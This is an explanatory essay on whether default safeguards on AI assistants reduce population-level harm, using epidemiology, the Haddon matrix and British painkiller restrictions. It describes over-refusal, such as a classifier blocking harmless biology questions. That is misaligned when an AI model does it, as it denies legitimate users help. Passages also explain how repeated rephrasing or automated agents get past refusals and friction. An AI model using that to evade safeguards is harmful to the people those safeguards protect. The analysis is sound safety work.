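# Do Universal Default Safeguards on AI Assistants Reduce Population-Level Harm?

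## What default safeguards are and what population-level harm means

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make these assistants build in protections. For example, an assistant may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, show a helpline number to someone who writes about suicide, or keep sexual role-play away from an account that seems to belong to a child. A *universal default safeguard* is a protection that applies to every user, without their choosing it, unless someone deliberately lifts it.

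A default safeguard can work in the conversation where it appears without reducing harm across the population. Someone who is refused may give up or may get the answer from another program, and someone with a good reason for asking may go without help. Population-level harm covers all of these people. *Net harm* is the total across every tool and every person, including harm the safeguard itself causes, and a safeguard reduces population-level harm only if that total falls.

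### The main defaults

Refusals are the most familiar default safeguard. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, while a user who asks for a roast will generally get one despite a default against abuse. OpenAI uses "default" only for rules that can be overridden. A wider sense is more useful for studying population-level harm, because a hard rule against bomb-making help also applies to every user without anyone opting in.

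Filters are separate programs that sit around the model. Many are classifiers, small AI models that read what the user sends or what the assistant writes and flag anything in a restricted category. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. When it flags a request, the system switches to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 5 at first, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design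 still trigger them. The classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

A partial answer falls between a full answer and a refusal. The assistant explains a subject in general terms but leaves out the detail that would make misuse practical. Some developers now train assistants specifically to do this, an approach called safe completion. With a warning, the assistant gives the full answer and adds a caution.

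For crisis referrals, Anthropic uses a classifier to screen Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic also offers a short digital safety plan that users write for themselves, for moments when suicidal thoughts come up.

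Age-based settings depend on estimating the user's age. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as general topics, hours of use and account age, and the estimate can count against the birth date the user entered. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the more protective settings. These block content including graphic violence, sexual role-play, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. An adult mistakenly given the teenage version can leave it by verifying their age through an outside company.

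### Passive and active protection, and friction

Injury researchers distinguish passive from active protection, which helps to sort these measures. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, called protection passive if it works without the cooperation of the person protected, and active if that person has to do something. For example, purifying a town's water is passive, while telling every household to boil its own is active. Airbags are passive because they inflate by themselves, while seat belts are active because people have to fasten them on each trip. Haddon favored passive measures, as Hosking, Ameratunga and colleagues recount in *A life course approach to injury prevention* (2011).

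A safeguard that is on by default can still be active, meaning that it protects people only if they do something. A helpline banner appears automatically, but the reader still has to call, and a warning works only if the reader heeds it. A refusal to help with a poisoning is passive, because it protects the intended victim without any action on their part. The victim need not even know that the assistant exists.

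*Friction* is added time, effort or warning that makes an action harder without making it impossible. Its effect depends a lot on how easily people can get around it. Some 1972 cars had buzzers and lights to remind people to wear their seat belts. Baker and Haddon reported that these had no substantial effect on belt use and that most people found ways to circumvent them. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had completed a sequence that included handling the belts. In early results, about half the drivers of those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without this feature.

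The comparison with cars is weak in one respect, because hardly anyone wants to defeat an airbag, but some of the people an assistant refuses do want to get around the refusal. For them, it works more like the buzzer, because they can rephrase the request, lie about their reasons, or use another program. The same refusal may fully protect against a passing impulse but only slow down someone who has a plan.

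Universal measures apply to every user, while targeted measures apply to people selected for more or less restriction. The companies use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on its GPT-6 Astra model, describes refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection as layers of a general system, with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic (2026) released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted and is available only to a limited group. This is *tiered access*, meaning stricter defaults for the public and looser ones for users whose identity or purpose has been checked.

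### Many people at low risk, or a few at high risk

The best-known argument for covering everyone comes from epidemiology. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects susceptible individuals, with a population strategy, which aims to lower everyone's risk a little. Doctors find the high-risk strategy natural. Its weakness is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In Rose's example, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and so about half of the cases. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was roughly twenty or more times as high, accounted for 13% of cases.

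This can also apply to an assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million ordinary users each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of coming to serious harm through it, which makes 100 cases a year. Another 100,000 users are 200 times as vulnerable, at one in 5,000, which adds 20 cases. A targeted measure that identified and fully protected every vulnerable user would prevent 20 of the 120 cases, while a universal measure that prevented only a fifth of all cases would prevent 24.

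The universal measure reaches more than four million people for each case it prevents, compared with 5,000 for the targeted one. Clinicians call the equivalent figure the number needed to treat. This number is lower when the outcome is more common, which *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* gives as the advantage of limiting an intervention to high-risk people. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the general pattern in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each participant.

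The pattern appears in at least one area where assistants now operate, suicide prevention. In *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022) re-examined a Swedish register study of 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. People whose first attempt was by poisoning had a far lower risk of later suicide than those who had used the most lethal methods, and 10.5% of them died by suicide during the follow-up. But because they made up 84% of the sample, they accounted for 74.4% of the deaths. Their risk was still very high, so the finding supports care for every such patient more directly than it supports a measure aimed at the whole public. A dementia study comes closer to the general population. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and found that most cases arose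 among people at normal risk.

A small high-risk group can also cause most of the harm. Suppose each of the 100 million ordinary users has a one-in-100-million chance of causing serious harm, which makes one expected case. If another 1,000 determined people each have a one-in-20 chance, they add 50 expected cases. Nearly all the harm then comes from those 1,000 people, and a default for everyone burdens 100 million people to reach them. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of anti-smoking strategies, notes that the high-risk approach can be more efficient when many cases arise in a high-risk group. Bad medical advice probably follows Rose's pattern, while attacks with pathogens or on computer networks probably depend on a few determined people.

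A count of harmful cases doesn't show how severe each one is. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. On this view, some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other users is large. A universal refusal can therefore make sense even when very few users are dangerous, if the harm is severe and the company cannot tell who those users are.

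Rose warned about the risks of the population strategy, and *Combating Disease Mongering* says those warnings seem to have been lost. When each person stands to gain so little, a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its rate of fatal complications was only about one in 1,000 a year. Rose was willing to presume some safety when a measure removed an abnormal exposure, such as smoking, but wanted evidence from the promoters of any measure that added something new. Default safeguards include both kinds of measure. Refusing to give a recipe that nobody could get before assistants existed removes an exposure that the assistant created. A filter that blocks a nurse's question about an overdose adds something new, so by Rose's standard the company that installs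 it should provide some proof that it is safe.

### An equation for net harm

These considerations fit into one line:

Net harm avoided = B × c × (1 − d) − R − K

B, R and K are amounts of harm over some period, measured in a common unit such as deaths or years of healthy life. The other two terms have no units.

- B is the harm that would occur through the assistant without the safeguard. It depends on how many people would come to harm or cause it, and how badly.
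- c is the share of B that the safeguard prevents there, within the assistant. It runs from 0 to 1.
- d is the displacement ratio, the harm that blocking causes elsewhere divided by the harm blocked. If everyone gives up, d is 0. If everyone does equal damage with another tool, d is 1. It exceeds 1 if the substitute is worse, as when people leave a cautious assistant for a reckless one.
- R is the harm from *risk compensation*, which is riskier behaviour by people who feel better protected. A user who assumes that the company has filtered out dangerous advice may stop checking the advice.
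- K is the harm from *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that were legitimate and safe to answer. A patient may misread a lab result, or an engineer may leave a security hole open.

Because the first three terms multiply, a safeguard that prevents nearly all harm within the assistant still does almost nothing to reduce overall harm if d is close to 1, and raising c further will not change that. K, however, grows with the number of legitimate requests, so a broad filter on a popular subject with few attackers can do net harm even if nobody goes elsewhere. The equation fits refusals and filters best, because a helpline banner may also prevent harm in which the assistant had no part. A full account would add that benefit to the right-hand side.

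Companies mostly publish other figures, such as refusal rates on test prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations (jailbreaks are attempts to get a model past its rules), up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't directly measure any of the five terms. The test's builders chose the prompts, so the results can't be used to estimate how many people send such prompts or what damage would follow, and B remains unknown. The refusal rate is closest to c, but c is a share of harm, while the refusal rate is a share of requests. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time. However, the classifiers and account checks around the model catch some of what it lets through.

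The remaining terms are harder to measure with these tests. A test ends at the refusal, so it cannot measure where a real user goes next (d), and measuring R would require observing how people's habits change once they trust the safeguard. A set of forbidden requests provides no information about K. Adding a matching set of harmless requests gives only the rate of mistaken refusals, but K depends on how much someone lost from each one.

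*AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* makes the stronger claim that pass-or-fail testing against a fixed adversary is a category error. It defines a safeguard as a relation between a model, the agents that use it and their environment, and argues that every safeguard depends on an assumption about the population that will use the model. Current safeguards assume human users, and that assumption fails when AI agents act on their own. "Category error" seems too harsh, since a refusal rate is still a fair way to compare two models on the same prompts. But it is hard to see how anyone could use that rate to estimate harm without specifying the population.

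### Where people disagree

People can accept the equation and still disagree about the conclusion, because they expect different terms to dominate. Defenders of universal defaults reason much as Rose and Haddon did. They argue that much harm happens to ordinary people in bad moments or under false impressions. These people will not turn on a protection themselves, and many will not look for a second tool after the first one declines. If they are right, d is small where most of the harm occurs, and a little inconvenience for everyone is justified.

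Sceptics answer that the people it matters most to stop will not give up when blocked. They can move to a competitor, or to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify. For these users d may be close to 1, depending largely on whether an equally good substitute exists. Anthropic defended its biology blocks by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available anywhere else, which amounts to claiming that d is well below 1. That claim holds only until another model matches those capabilities.

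Another worry is that people become less careful when they are protected, which is called risk compensation. The *offset* is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that risk compensation cancels. An offset of a tenth would be a reason to adjust the estimated benefit, while a complete offset would be a reason to drop the measure.

Advocates of targeting mostly accept the aim of universal filters but object that they slow down millions of people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people who defend computer systems. Concentrating on the few dangerous or vulnerable users would burden fewer people, if a company could identify those users. Medicine has managed this where it had a good test, as when newborn screening for phenylketonuria identifies the babies who need a special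 diet. Without a good test, targeting can fail badly. Turner and colleagues note that among people who had a formal risk assessment before they died by suicide, the vast majority had been rated low risk, and a company reading a chat usually has less information than a clinician in the room. Anthropic concedes that Claude typically cannot verify what users tell it about themselves or their intentions. Checking a credential is easier than detecting an intention, which is one practical argument for tiered access, where professionals can prove who they are and everyone else stays under the default.

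## The Haddon matrix applied to AI assistants

A refusal works at the moment someone asks an assistant for something harmful. Other measures can reduce the same harm earlier or later. The best-known framework for finding them is the *Haddon matrix*, developed by William Haddon, the physician who distinguished passive from active protection and became the first head of the US federal highway safety agency in 1966. The matrix sorts measures by when they work and what they change.

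### Injury as a transfer of energy

Early accident research mostly looked for the failings of the people involved. Hugh De Haven instead studied why some people survived. As an Allied pilot in the First World War, he had survived a serious crash while others died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet, and found that survival depended on how the body met the impact as well as on speed. Haddon drew the practical lesson in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from the late 1960s, where he argued that good design can save lives in crashes that nobody can prevent.

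The psychologist James Gibson stated in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon recalled reaching much the same view three months after Gibson, without having read him.

Haddon treated energy the way epidemiologists treat a germ. Epidemiologists call the cause of the damage the agent, whatever carries it the vehicle, and the person harmed the host. In malaria, these are the parasite, the mosquito and the patient, and in a car crash they are mechanical energy, the car and the person injured. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to an AI agent, which is a program that takes actions on its own.) Drowning fits less neatly, but Haddon included it because water interferes with the body's normal energy exchange.

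This view is useful because the damage depends on how much energy reaches the body and how fast. Astronauts absorb a lot of energy at launch without injury because it reaches them slowly enough for a healthy body to tolerate. An engineer who cannot prevent a collision can therefore still slow the transfer of energy, spread it across the body with a seat belt, or put a barrier in its way.

### The matrix and the ten strategies

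The matrix has a row for each phase (before, during and after the event) and a column for each thing that someone could change. Haddon's simplest version had three columns, for the person, the vehicle and the environment, and he often split the environment into physical and social. Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* uses this four-column form. Filled in with examples from Haddon's papers and from Hosking and colleagues, it looks like this for a car crash:

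| | Person | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Driving skill, sobriety | Good brakes, visible bodywork | Barriers between pedestrians and traffic | Speed limits, graduated licences |
| During | Wearing a seat belt | Airbags, steering columns that absorb energy | Median barriers, signposts that give way | Laws requiring seat belts |
| After | First-aid knowledge | Fuel tanks that don't leak | Ambulances and hospitals within reach | Training rules for ambulance crews |

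A measure belongs in the phase when it takes effect. For example, a factory installs an airbag years before any crash, but the airbag belongs in the crash phase because that is when it works.

Some accounts date the matrix to 1970. Haddon's own references trace it to papers from 1968 and 1972. The 1968 paper, *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma*, already names the precrash, crash and postcrash phases. The year 1970 belongs to his ten strategies, which he published that May in a short article called "On the Escape of Tigers". He developed them further in 1973, and in 1980 extended them from energy to hazards of every kind. The 1980 list, with some of his examples, runs:

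1. Prevent the creation of the hazard (produce no plutonium).
2. Reduce the amount of it (less lead in paint).
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists (pasteurise milk).
4. Modify the rate or spread of its release (brakes, shutoff valves).
5. Separate it from people in time or space (evacuation).
6. Put a material barrier in between (surgeon's gloves).
7. Change its basic qualities (roadside poles that break away).
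8. Make people or things more resistant (immunisation).
9. Begin to counter damage already done (rescue the shipwrecked).
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate (physical rehabilitation).

A refusal usually belongs to the third strategy, because the model still has the dangerous ability and the developer stops the model from using it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, came closer to the first strategy when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can modify them, and training away refusals takes less work than adding an ability the model never had.

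Haddon expected most problems to need measures from several phases. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2011) calls combining such measures a guiding principle of injury control. It cites an estimate that car standards based on Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

### Why he preferred passive measures

Haddon argued mainly from the record of public health, where agencies had consistently found that measures worked much better when they did not need the public's continued cooperation. Before the polio vaccine, for example, officials tried to keep children away from swimming pools. The vaccine acted later in the chain of events and required no lasting change in behaviour.

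Persuasion, by contrast, had a poor record. Baker and Haddon described a test in a town with two cable networks, only one of which carried professionally made television messages about seat belts. The messages ran many times but did not increase belt use. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, give the likely reason. A passive measure doesn't depend on people knowing what to do, wanting to do it, and doing it correctly every time, so it can protect a whole population. They note that most of the ten strategies point towards passive measures.

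Haddon's argument was also political. He believed carmakers had talked about drivers' responsibility for years in order to avoid building safer cars. He thought asking for passive protection forced people to examine what each party should do, including the executives who could change the product.

Favouring passive measures may have delayed seat-belt laws while supporters of these measures argued for airbags, according to a criticism reported in *Applying the Haddon Matrix in the context of work-related road safety* (Murray, Watson and colleagues, 2017). Something similar could happen with assistants if work on refusals took attention away from less automatic measures, such as helping victims to remove images.

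### A matrix for assistants

For an assistant, the vehicle is the model and the filters around it. The physical environment is mostly technical and includes devices, websites and other AI tools. The event can be defined as the period from the request until someone first acts on the answer, but a different boundary would move some entries to another row.

| | Person at risk | Assistant | Technical environment | Social environment |
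|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A safety plan that a Claude user writes ahead of a crisis | Cyberattack material left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Claude Mythos 5 open only to a limited group | Laws against the harmful act |
| During | A warning or helpline banner, if the user acts on it | Refusals, partial answers, classifiers | Sandboxes, spending caps and narrow permissions for AI agents | A person who must approve irreversible actions |
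| After | Advice from a poison centre, hospital care | Detection after the fact, reversal of an AI agent's actions | Removal of harmful material from websites | Prosecution, lawsuits by victims |

The entries for AI agents come from *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for them. A sandbox is a closed-off space where a program can act without affecting anything outside. The survey recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, checking its actions before and after they happen, and undoing them where possible. Human approval suits high-stakes actions but adds cost and slows the system's responses.

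Refusals fill only one of the twelve cells. Universal defaults, more broadly defined, fill a few more, since a helpline banner and a change to the training data also apply to every user. This focus on the assistant's column seems common in AI governance. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, many emerging practices focus on the model, through testing and safeguards on its inputs and outputs.

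A refusal fills only one of the matrix's twelve cells, but it might prevent more harm than several other entries together. Haddon warned that the matrix helps people consider their options but not choose between them. Baker and Haddon added that the biggest cause of a harm is not always the best thing to change, since a guardrail helps even when drinking caused the crash. So even if malicious users cause most of the damage, the best measure may not be one aimed at them.

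Still, refusals leave some important cells empty. A refusal by ChatGPT has no effect on a model running on someone's own computer, or on a website built to do what ChatGPT won't. Nor does it help anyone who has already come to harm. Someone who has swallowed a poison needs a hospital, and someone whose private images are online needs them taken down. A refusal can even interfere with help after the harm, which is the bottom row of the matrix. A filter that blocks all detailed questions about a poison will also block a parent whose child has just drunk some.

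### One case: sexual images of a real person

Suppose a man has an ordinary photograph of a colleague and wants an AI tool to turn it into a naked picture. The colleague is the person at risk, and she may never have used an AI tool. The event begins when he asks the tool for the picture and ends when he first shows it to someone else.

Before the event, a potential victim could keep photographs of herself off the internet, but this asks a lot of her and puts the burden on the victim, which was Haddon's complaint about road safety. Developers can do more. In 2022, Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for its Stable Diffusion 2.0 image generator, although the model had open weights and users could train it further on any images they liked. In the technical environment, websites that offer to "undress" a photograph are the obvious target, and San Francisco's city attorney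 sued the operators of 16 of them in 2024. In the social environment, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent.

During the event, a refusal protects the colleague very well. OpenAI's usage policies forbid intimate content made without consent, and if the tool enforces that rule, she is safe from that tool without having to know that anyone tried. Her own cell in the matrix is nearly empty because she isn't present. OpenAI's Sora video app was a partial exception, because in 2025 it let people decide who could use their likeness. If he gets the picture from another tool and sends it over Instagram, a nudity filter, on by default for teenagers, may blur it for the recipient. The social column depends on informal checks, such as a friend who objects.

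After the event, a helpline can support her. The company whose tool he used can close his account, and hidden data in the file may show which tool made the picture, though a screenshot removes that data. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British charity, creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's device, which participating companies use to find and block copies. In the social column, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes it a crime to publish such an image, even a fabricated one. It doesn't give victims a right to sue, but a 2022 federal law does for intimate images, though it applies less clearly to fabricated ones.

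The post-event row matters more here than in a car crash, because an image can do harm again each time someone new sees it, and removing it prevents later viewings. Removal also works whichever tool made the image, so it covers images that people made with another tool after an assistant refused.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people ask a mainstream assistant for such images and it refuses them all. If 60 give up and 40 go to an undressing site, the refusal prevents 60 images. If quick removal then halves the harm from the other 40, it prevents the equivalent of another 20. But if only 10 people give up, the refusal prevents 10 images and removal prevents the equivalent of 45. Measures taken afterwards, such as removal, therefore matter more when people can easily switch tools.

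However, removal is mostly an active measure, and its weakness, as Haddon would have expected, is that it depends on the victim. She has to learn that the image exists, find it, and send a request. The fingerprint service becomes passive once she has used it, but she needs a copy of the image to use it, and a fabricated picture may circulate for weeks among people she doesn't know.

### Where the comparison with crashes breaks down

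Some people deliberately try to get around an AI assistant's refusals, whereas drivers usually hit guardrails by accident. Haddon's methods can still apply to deliberate harm, and he counted weapons and warring regimes among the hazards his strategies covered. Murray and colleagues list later studies that applied his work to pesticide self-poisoning and rape. Sleet and colleagues recount that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began applying epidemiology to violence in the 1980s and later ran trials of programmes to prevent it among young people.

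The Haddon matrix describes a single event and has no place for a second attempt by another route. Anyone applying it to AI assistants has to add the displacement ratio separately and check whether each measure still works when the person switches tools.

A different problem is that the "person" column combines people in different roles. A user in distress may be the victim, the man in the example above is the offender, and a nurse asking about overdoses is neither. Haddon faced a milder version of this problem with road crashes, and in 1972 he showed how to split the human column into six columns for drivers, passengers, pedestrians, motorcyclists, bicyclists and others. Assistants could likewise have separate columns for users who may be hurt, users who may hurt others, users with a legitimate purpose, and people who never use the assistant.

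Splitting the column shows that the same refusal can protect an intended victim, give no help by itself to a user in distress, and harm a nurse with an urgent question. The usual crash matrix has nowhere to record harm from the safeguard itself, because an airbag hardly affects a driver who never crashes. Hosking and colleagues describe a later extension by the injury researcher Carol Runyan that partly fills this gap. She added a third dimension for choosing between measures, with criteria such as effectiveness, cost and equity.

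Dangerous information also has no measurable equivalent of energy. Engineers can measure the force on a driver's chest and compare it with what a chest can withstand, but the same paragraph may be useless to one reader and give another the one detail they lacked. Giving a partial answer resembles Haddon's second strategy, reducing the amount of the hazard, but the developer has to guess how much detail is safe.

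### Safeguards and the population they assume

Even an engineer's threshold for injury depends on the person. Haddon concentrated on the deceleration that what he called a "properly packaged human adult" could survive, but a child's threshold is different. Some early American airbags were designed for grown men, and they killed children and small women even though they worked as intended.

*AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument about assistants. An affordance is what an object lets someone do, as a handle lets someone pull a door. The paper builds on the sociologist Jenny Davis's 2020 framework, in which what a technology affords depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the design. It proposes that analysts first identify a safeguard's "embedded population assumption", the combination of users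 and surroundings for which the developers calibrated it, and then ask whether the safeguard would still work if that combination changed.

The paper sorts safeguards into three classes, each with its own typical way of failing:

- *Suppressive* safeguards hold a capability back. A refusal is the plainest example. It assumes that users will not find a wording that gets through, which becomes less likely once some of them share successful wordings or have software search for them.
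- *Frictional* safeguards, such as delays, warnings and limits on the number of requests, assume that users get tired or have second thoughts.
- *Allocative* safeguards give a capability to some users and withhold it from others, as age checks and tiered access do. They assume that the account and the person behind it match, which fails if someone lends out a login or lets an AI agent use it.

Friction is least reliable against AI agents, which can keep trying long after a person would give up. Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard takes ten minutes and has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Someone who gives up after three attempts has a 0.3% chance of getting through, while a program that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a chance of about 63%. A test that used only human testers would have made the same safeguard look excellent.

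The paper's claim that AI agents break the assumptions behind current safeguards holds for warnings and delays, which depend on human psychology, but not for all safeguards. A spending cap limits a program as well as a person, and a sandbox doesn't rely on the user losing interest. These measures are part of the technical environment and, like a guardrail, work regardless of who the user is. Requiring human approval is less secure than it looks because it depends on a person reading each request carefully, which may not happen when an agent sends hundreds of requests a day.

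The paper proposes designing safeguards to be robust across many populations of agents instead of hardening them against one fixed attacker. This is sensible, but developers can't test against users who don't exist yet. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a more limited option, in which rules tighten when the system is uncertain or detects a possible attack. This would spare ordinary users some of the mistaken blocks that strict settings cause. But it requires a detector for suspicious behaviour, which developers also have to calibrate on some population.

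## What passive safety measures achieved in other fields

When an AI assistant refuses someone, the company that runs it usually can't see what that person does next. Public health researchers have better data, because death certificates record how people died, whatever the method. Their evaluations are some of the best evidence on *displacement*, which is blocked harm that reappears through another tool, method, place or person.

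Car safety standards offer little evidence on displacement, since drivers don't want to crash. The informative cases are those where people wanted what a regulator or company took away. Many come from *means restriction*, which tries to prevent suicide by making a lethal method harder to obtain. The strongest contrary case comes from drug policy.

### Britain's limits on paracetamol packs

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller and the drug that people in Britain most often take in overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited the size of the packs that shops and pharmacies could sell. It limited aspirin too, so that people would not switch to it. This passive measure was meant to leave fewer tablets in the home, partly because many hospital patients interviewed after an overdose had acted on impulse and used tablets they already had there.

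The law took effect everywhere at once, which left no untouched region for comparison. Researchers therefore used an *interrupted time series*. They fit a line to the deaths before the law, extend it past the law's start, and compare it with what happened. With t counting the years or quarters since the data begin, the model is:

Deaths = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × (0 before the law, 1 after) + β₃ × (time since the law) + error

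Here β₀ and β₁ describe the level and trend before the law, β₂ is a sudden step when the law starts, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. A step when the law starts is more persuasive than a change in slope, because few influences on suicide change overnight, while slopes drift for many reasons. Neighbouring years also tend to resemble each other, which can make the results look more or less certain than they are, so researchers normally correct for this.

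Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, applied this model to about 2,200 deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2004. The death rate peaked at 8.8 per million in 1997 and fell to 5.3 by 2004. They estimated an immediate drop of 2.69 per million when the regulations took effect, which on its own looks like a clear success.

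But Morgan and colleagues also checked whether deaths involving other drugs had fallen similarly. They divided each comparison series by the paracetamol series and looked for a break in the ratio. They found none for aspirin or antidepressants, because deaths involving those drugs had fallen in much the same way at about the same time. Something else may already have been reducing drug-poisoning deaths in general when the law took effect. They concluded there was little evidence that the limits had caused the fall in paracetamol deaths.

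Their results were more mixed than that conclusion. The ratio between paracetamol deaths and non-drug suicides did change abruptly in 1999, because paracetamol deaths dropped suddenly and non-drug suicides did not. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), a commentary published the same day, also argued that the comparison drugs were poor controls. The law covered aspirin too, so a fall in aspirin deaths could be evidence that it worked. Meanwhile, doctors were moving patients to newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose. These points are reasonable, especially the one about aspirin, but Buckley and Gunnell offered a separate explanation for each control after seeing the results, and almost any policy could be defended that way. They also acknowledged that two Scottish studies had found no change.

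Gunnell also worked on a longer follow-up, *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013), which used quarterly data up to the end of 2009. It estimated 17 fewer paracetamol deaths by suicide or of undetermined intent per quarter than the pre-1998 trend predicted (95% confidence interval 9 to 25). That is a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. Deaths from other drugs also fell, by 25%, but without a sudden drop in 1998, and adjusting for them barely changed the result.

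Manufacturers had started changing their packs in early 1998, nine months before the law. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting point back to January, the reduction remained but the sudden drop disappeared. The figure of 765 also assumes that the mid-1990s trend would have continued for another decade. A more conservative estimate, which assumed that deaths would not have risen further without the law, was a 35% reduction. The law probably did save lives, but how many is much less certain.

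Suicides by all methods together fell gradually after 1998, which is weak evidence that people did not switch to other methods. Seventeen fewer deaths a quarter is about 70 a year, while England and Wales recorded roughly 5,000 suicides and undetermined deaths a year. Even if all 70 people had died in another way, the total would have been less than 1.5% higher. Hawton and colleagues acknowledged that they could not estimate how many people had switched methods.

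Non-fatal overdoses provide better evidence. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation*, found that non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not become rarer at Oxford's hospital, averaging 567 a year before the law and about 602 after it. Earlier work by the same group had found that overdoses became smaller. So the law apparently didn't stop people from taking overdoses, but more of them lived. Much displacement is unlikely, because most of these people never met a barrier and took what was available, which was less than before. The closest equivalent among the safeguards on AI assistants is probably the partial answer.

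Gunnell and colleagues also looked for harm to ordinary users. If smaller packs had pushed people in pain towards anti-inflammatory drugs, which can damage the stomach, admissions for stomach bleeding should have risen. They found no such increase, although growing use of anti-ulcer drugs may have hidden one.

Paracetamol overdoses remained a large problem after the law. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (Ali, Radley and De Paoli, 2025) reports about 5,800 hospital admissions a year for them in Scotland between 2010 and 2021.

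### Removing a painkiller altogether

Co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller, accounted for about a fifth of drug-poisoning suicides in England and Wales in the late 1990s. In January 2005 the British authorities announced that they would withdraw it by the end of 2007. Withdrawal was a much stricter measure than reducing pack sizes, and it gave patients and doctors an obvious reason to look for substitutes.

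*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) compared painkiller prescriptions and suicides in 2005–2010 with the trend of the previous seven years. Prescriptions for six painkillers other than co-proxamol rose by 15%. Suicides involving co-proxamol fell by 21 a quarter, or about 500 over the six years. The drug was involved in an average of 228 suicides a year in 1998–2004 and 19 a year in 2008–2010.

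Suicides involving other painkillers rose by 4 a quarter, a change that was not statistically significant. Dividing 4 by the 21 deaths prevented each quarter gives a crude estimate of about 0.2 for the displacement ratio, d, so roughly a fifth of the prevented deaths may have been replaced by suicides involving other painkillers. The confidence interval for the other painkillers runs from 8 fewer deaths a quarter to 16 more, and the upper end would put d at about 0.75.

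It also leaves out every method other than painkillers. Hawton and colleagues could not test for a shift to methods other than poisoning, partly because the 2008 recession was also affecting suicides. Total suicides rose by an estimated 11 a quarter, with an interval from 81 fewer to 104 more, so the data could not have revealed a fall of 21 even if nobody had switched methods. They argued, plausibly, that substitution was probably small because people often seem to prefer a particular method, but the study did not show this.

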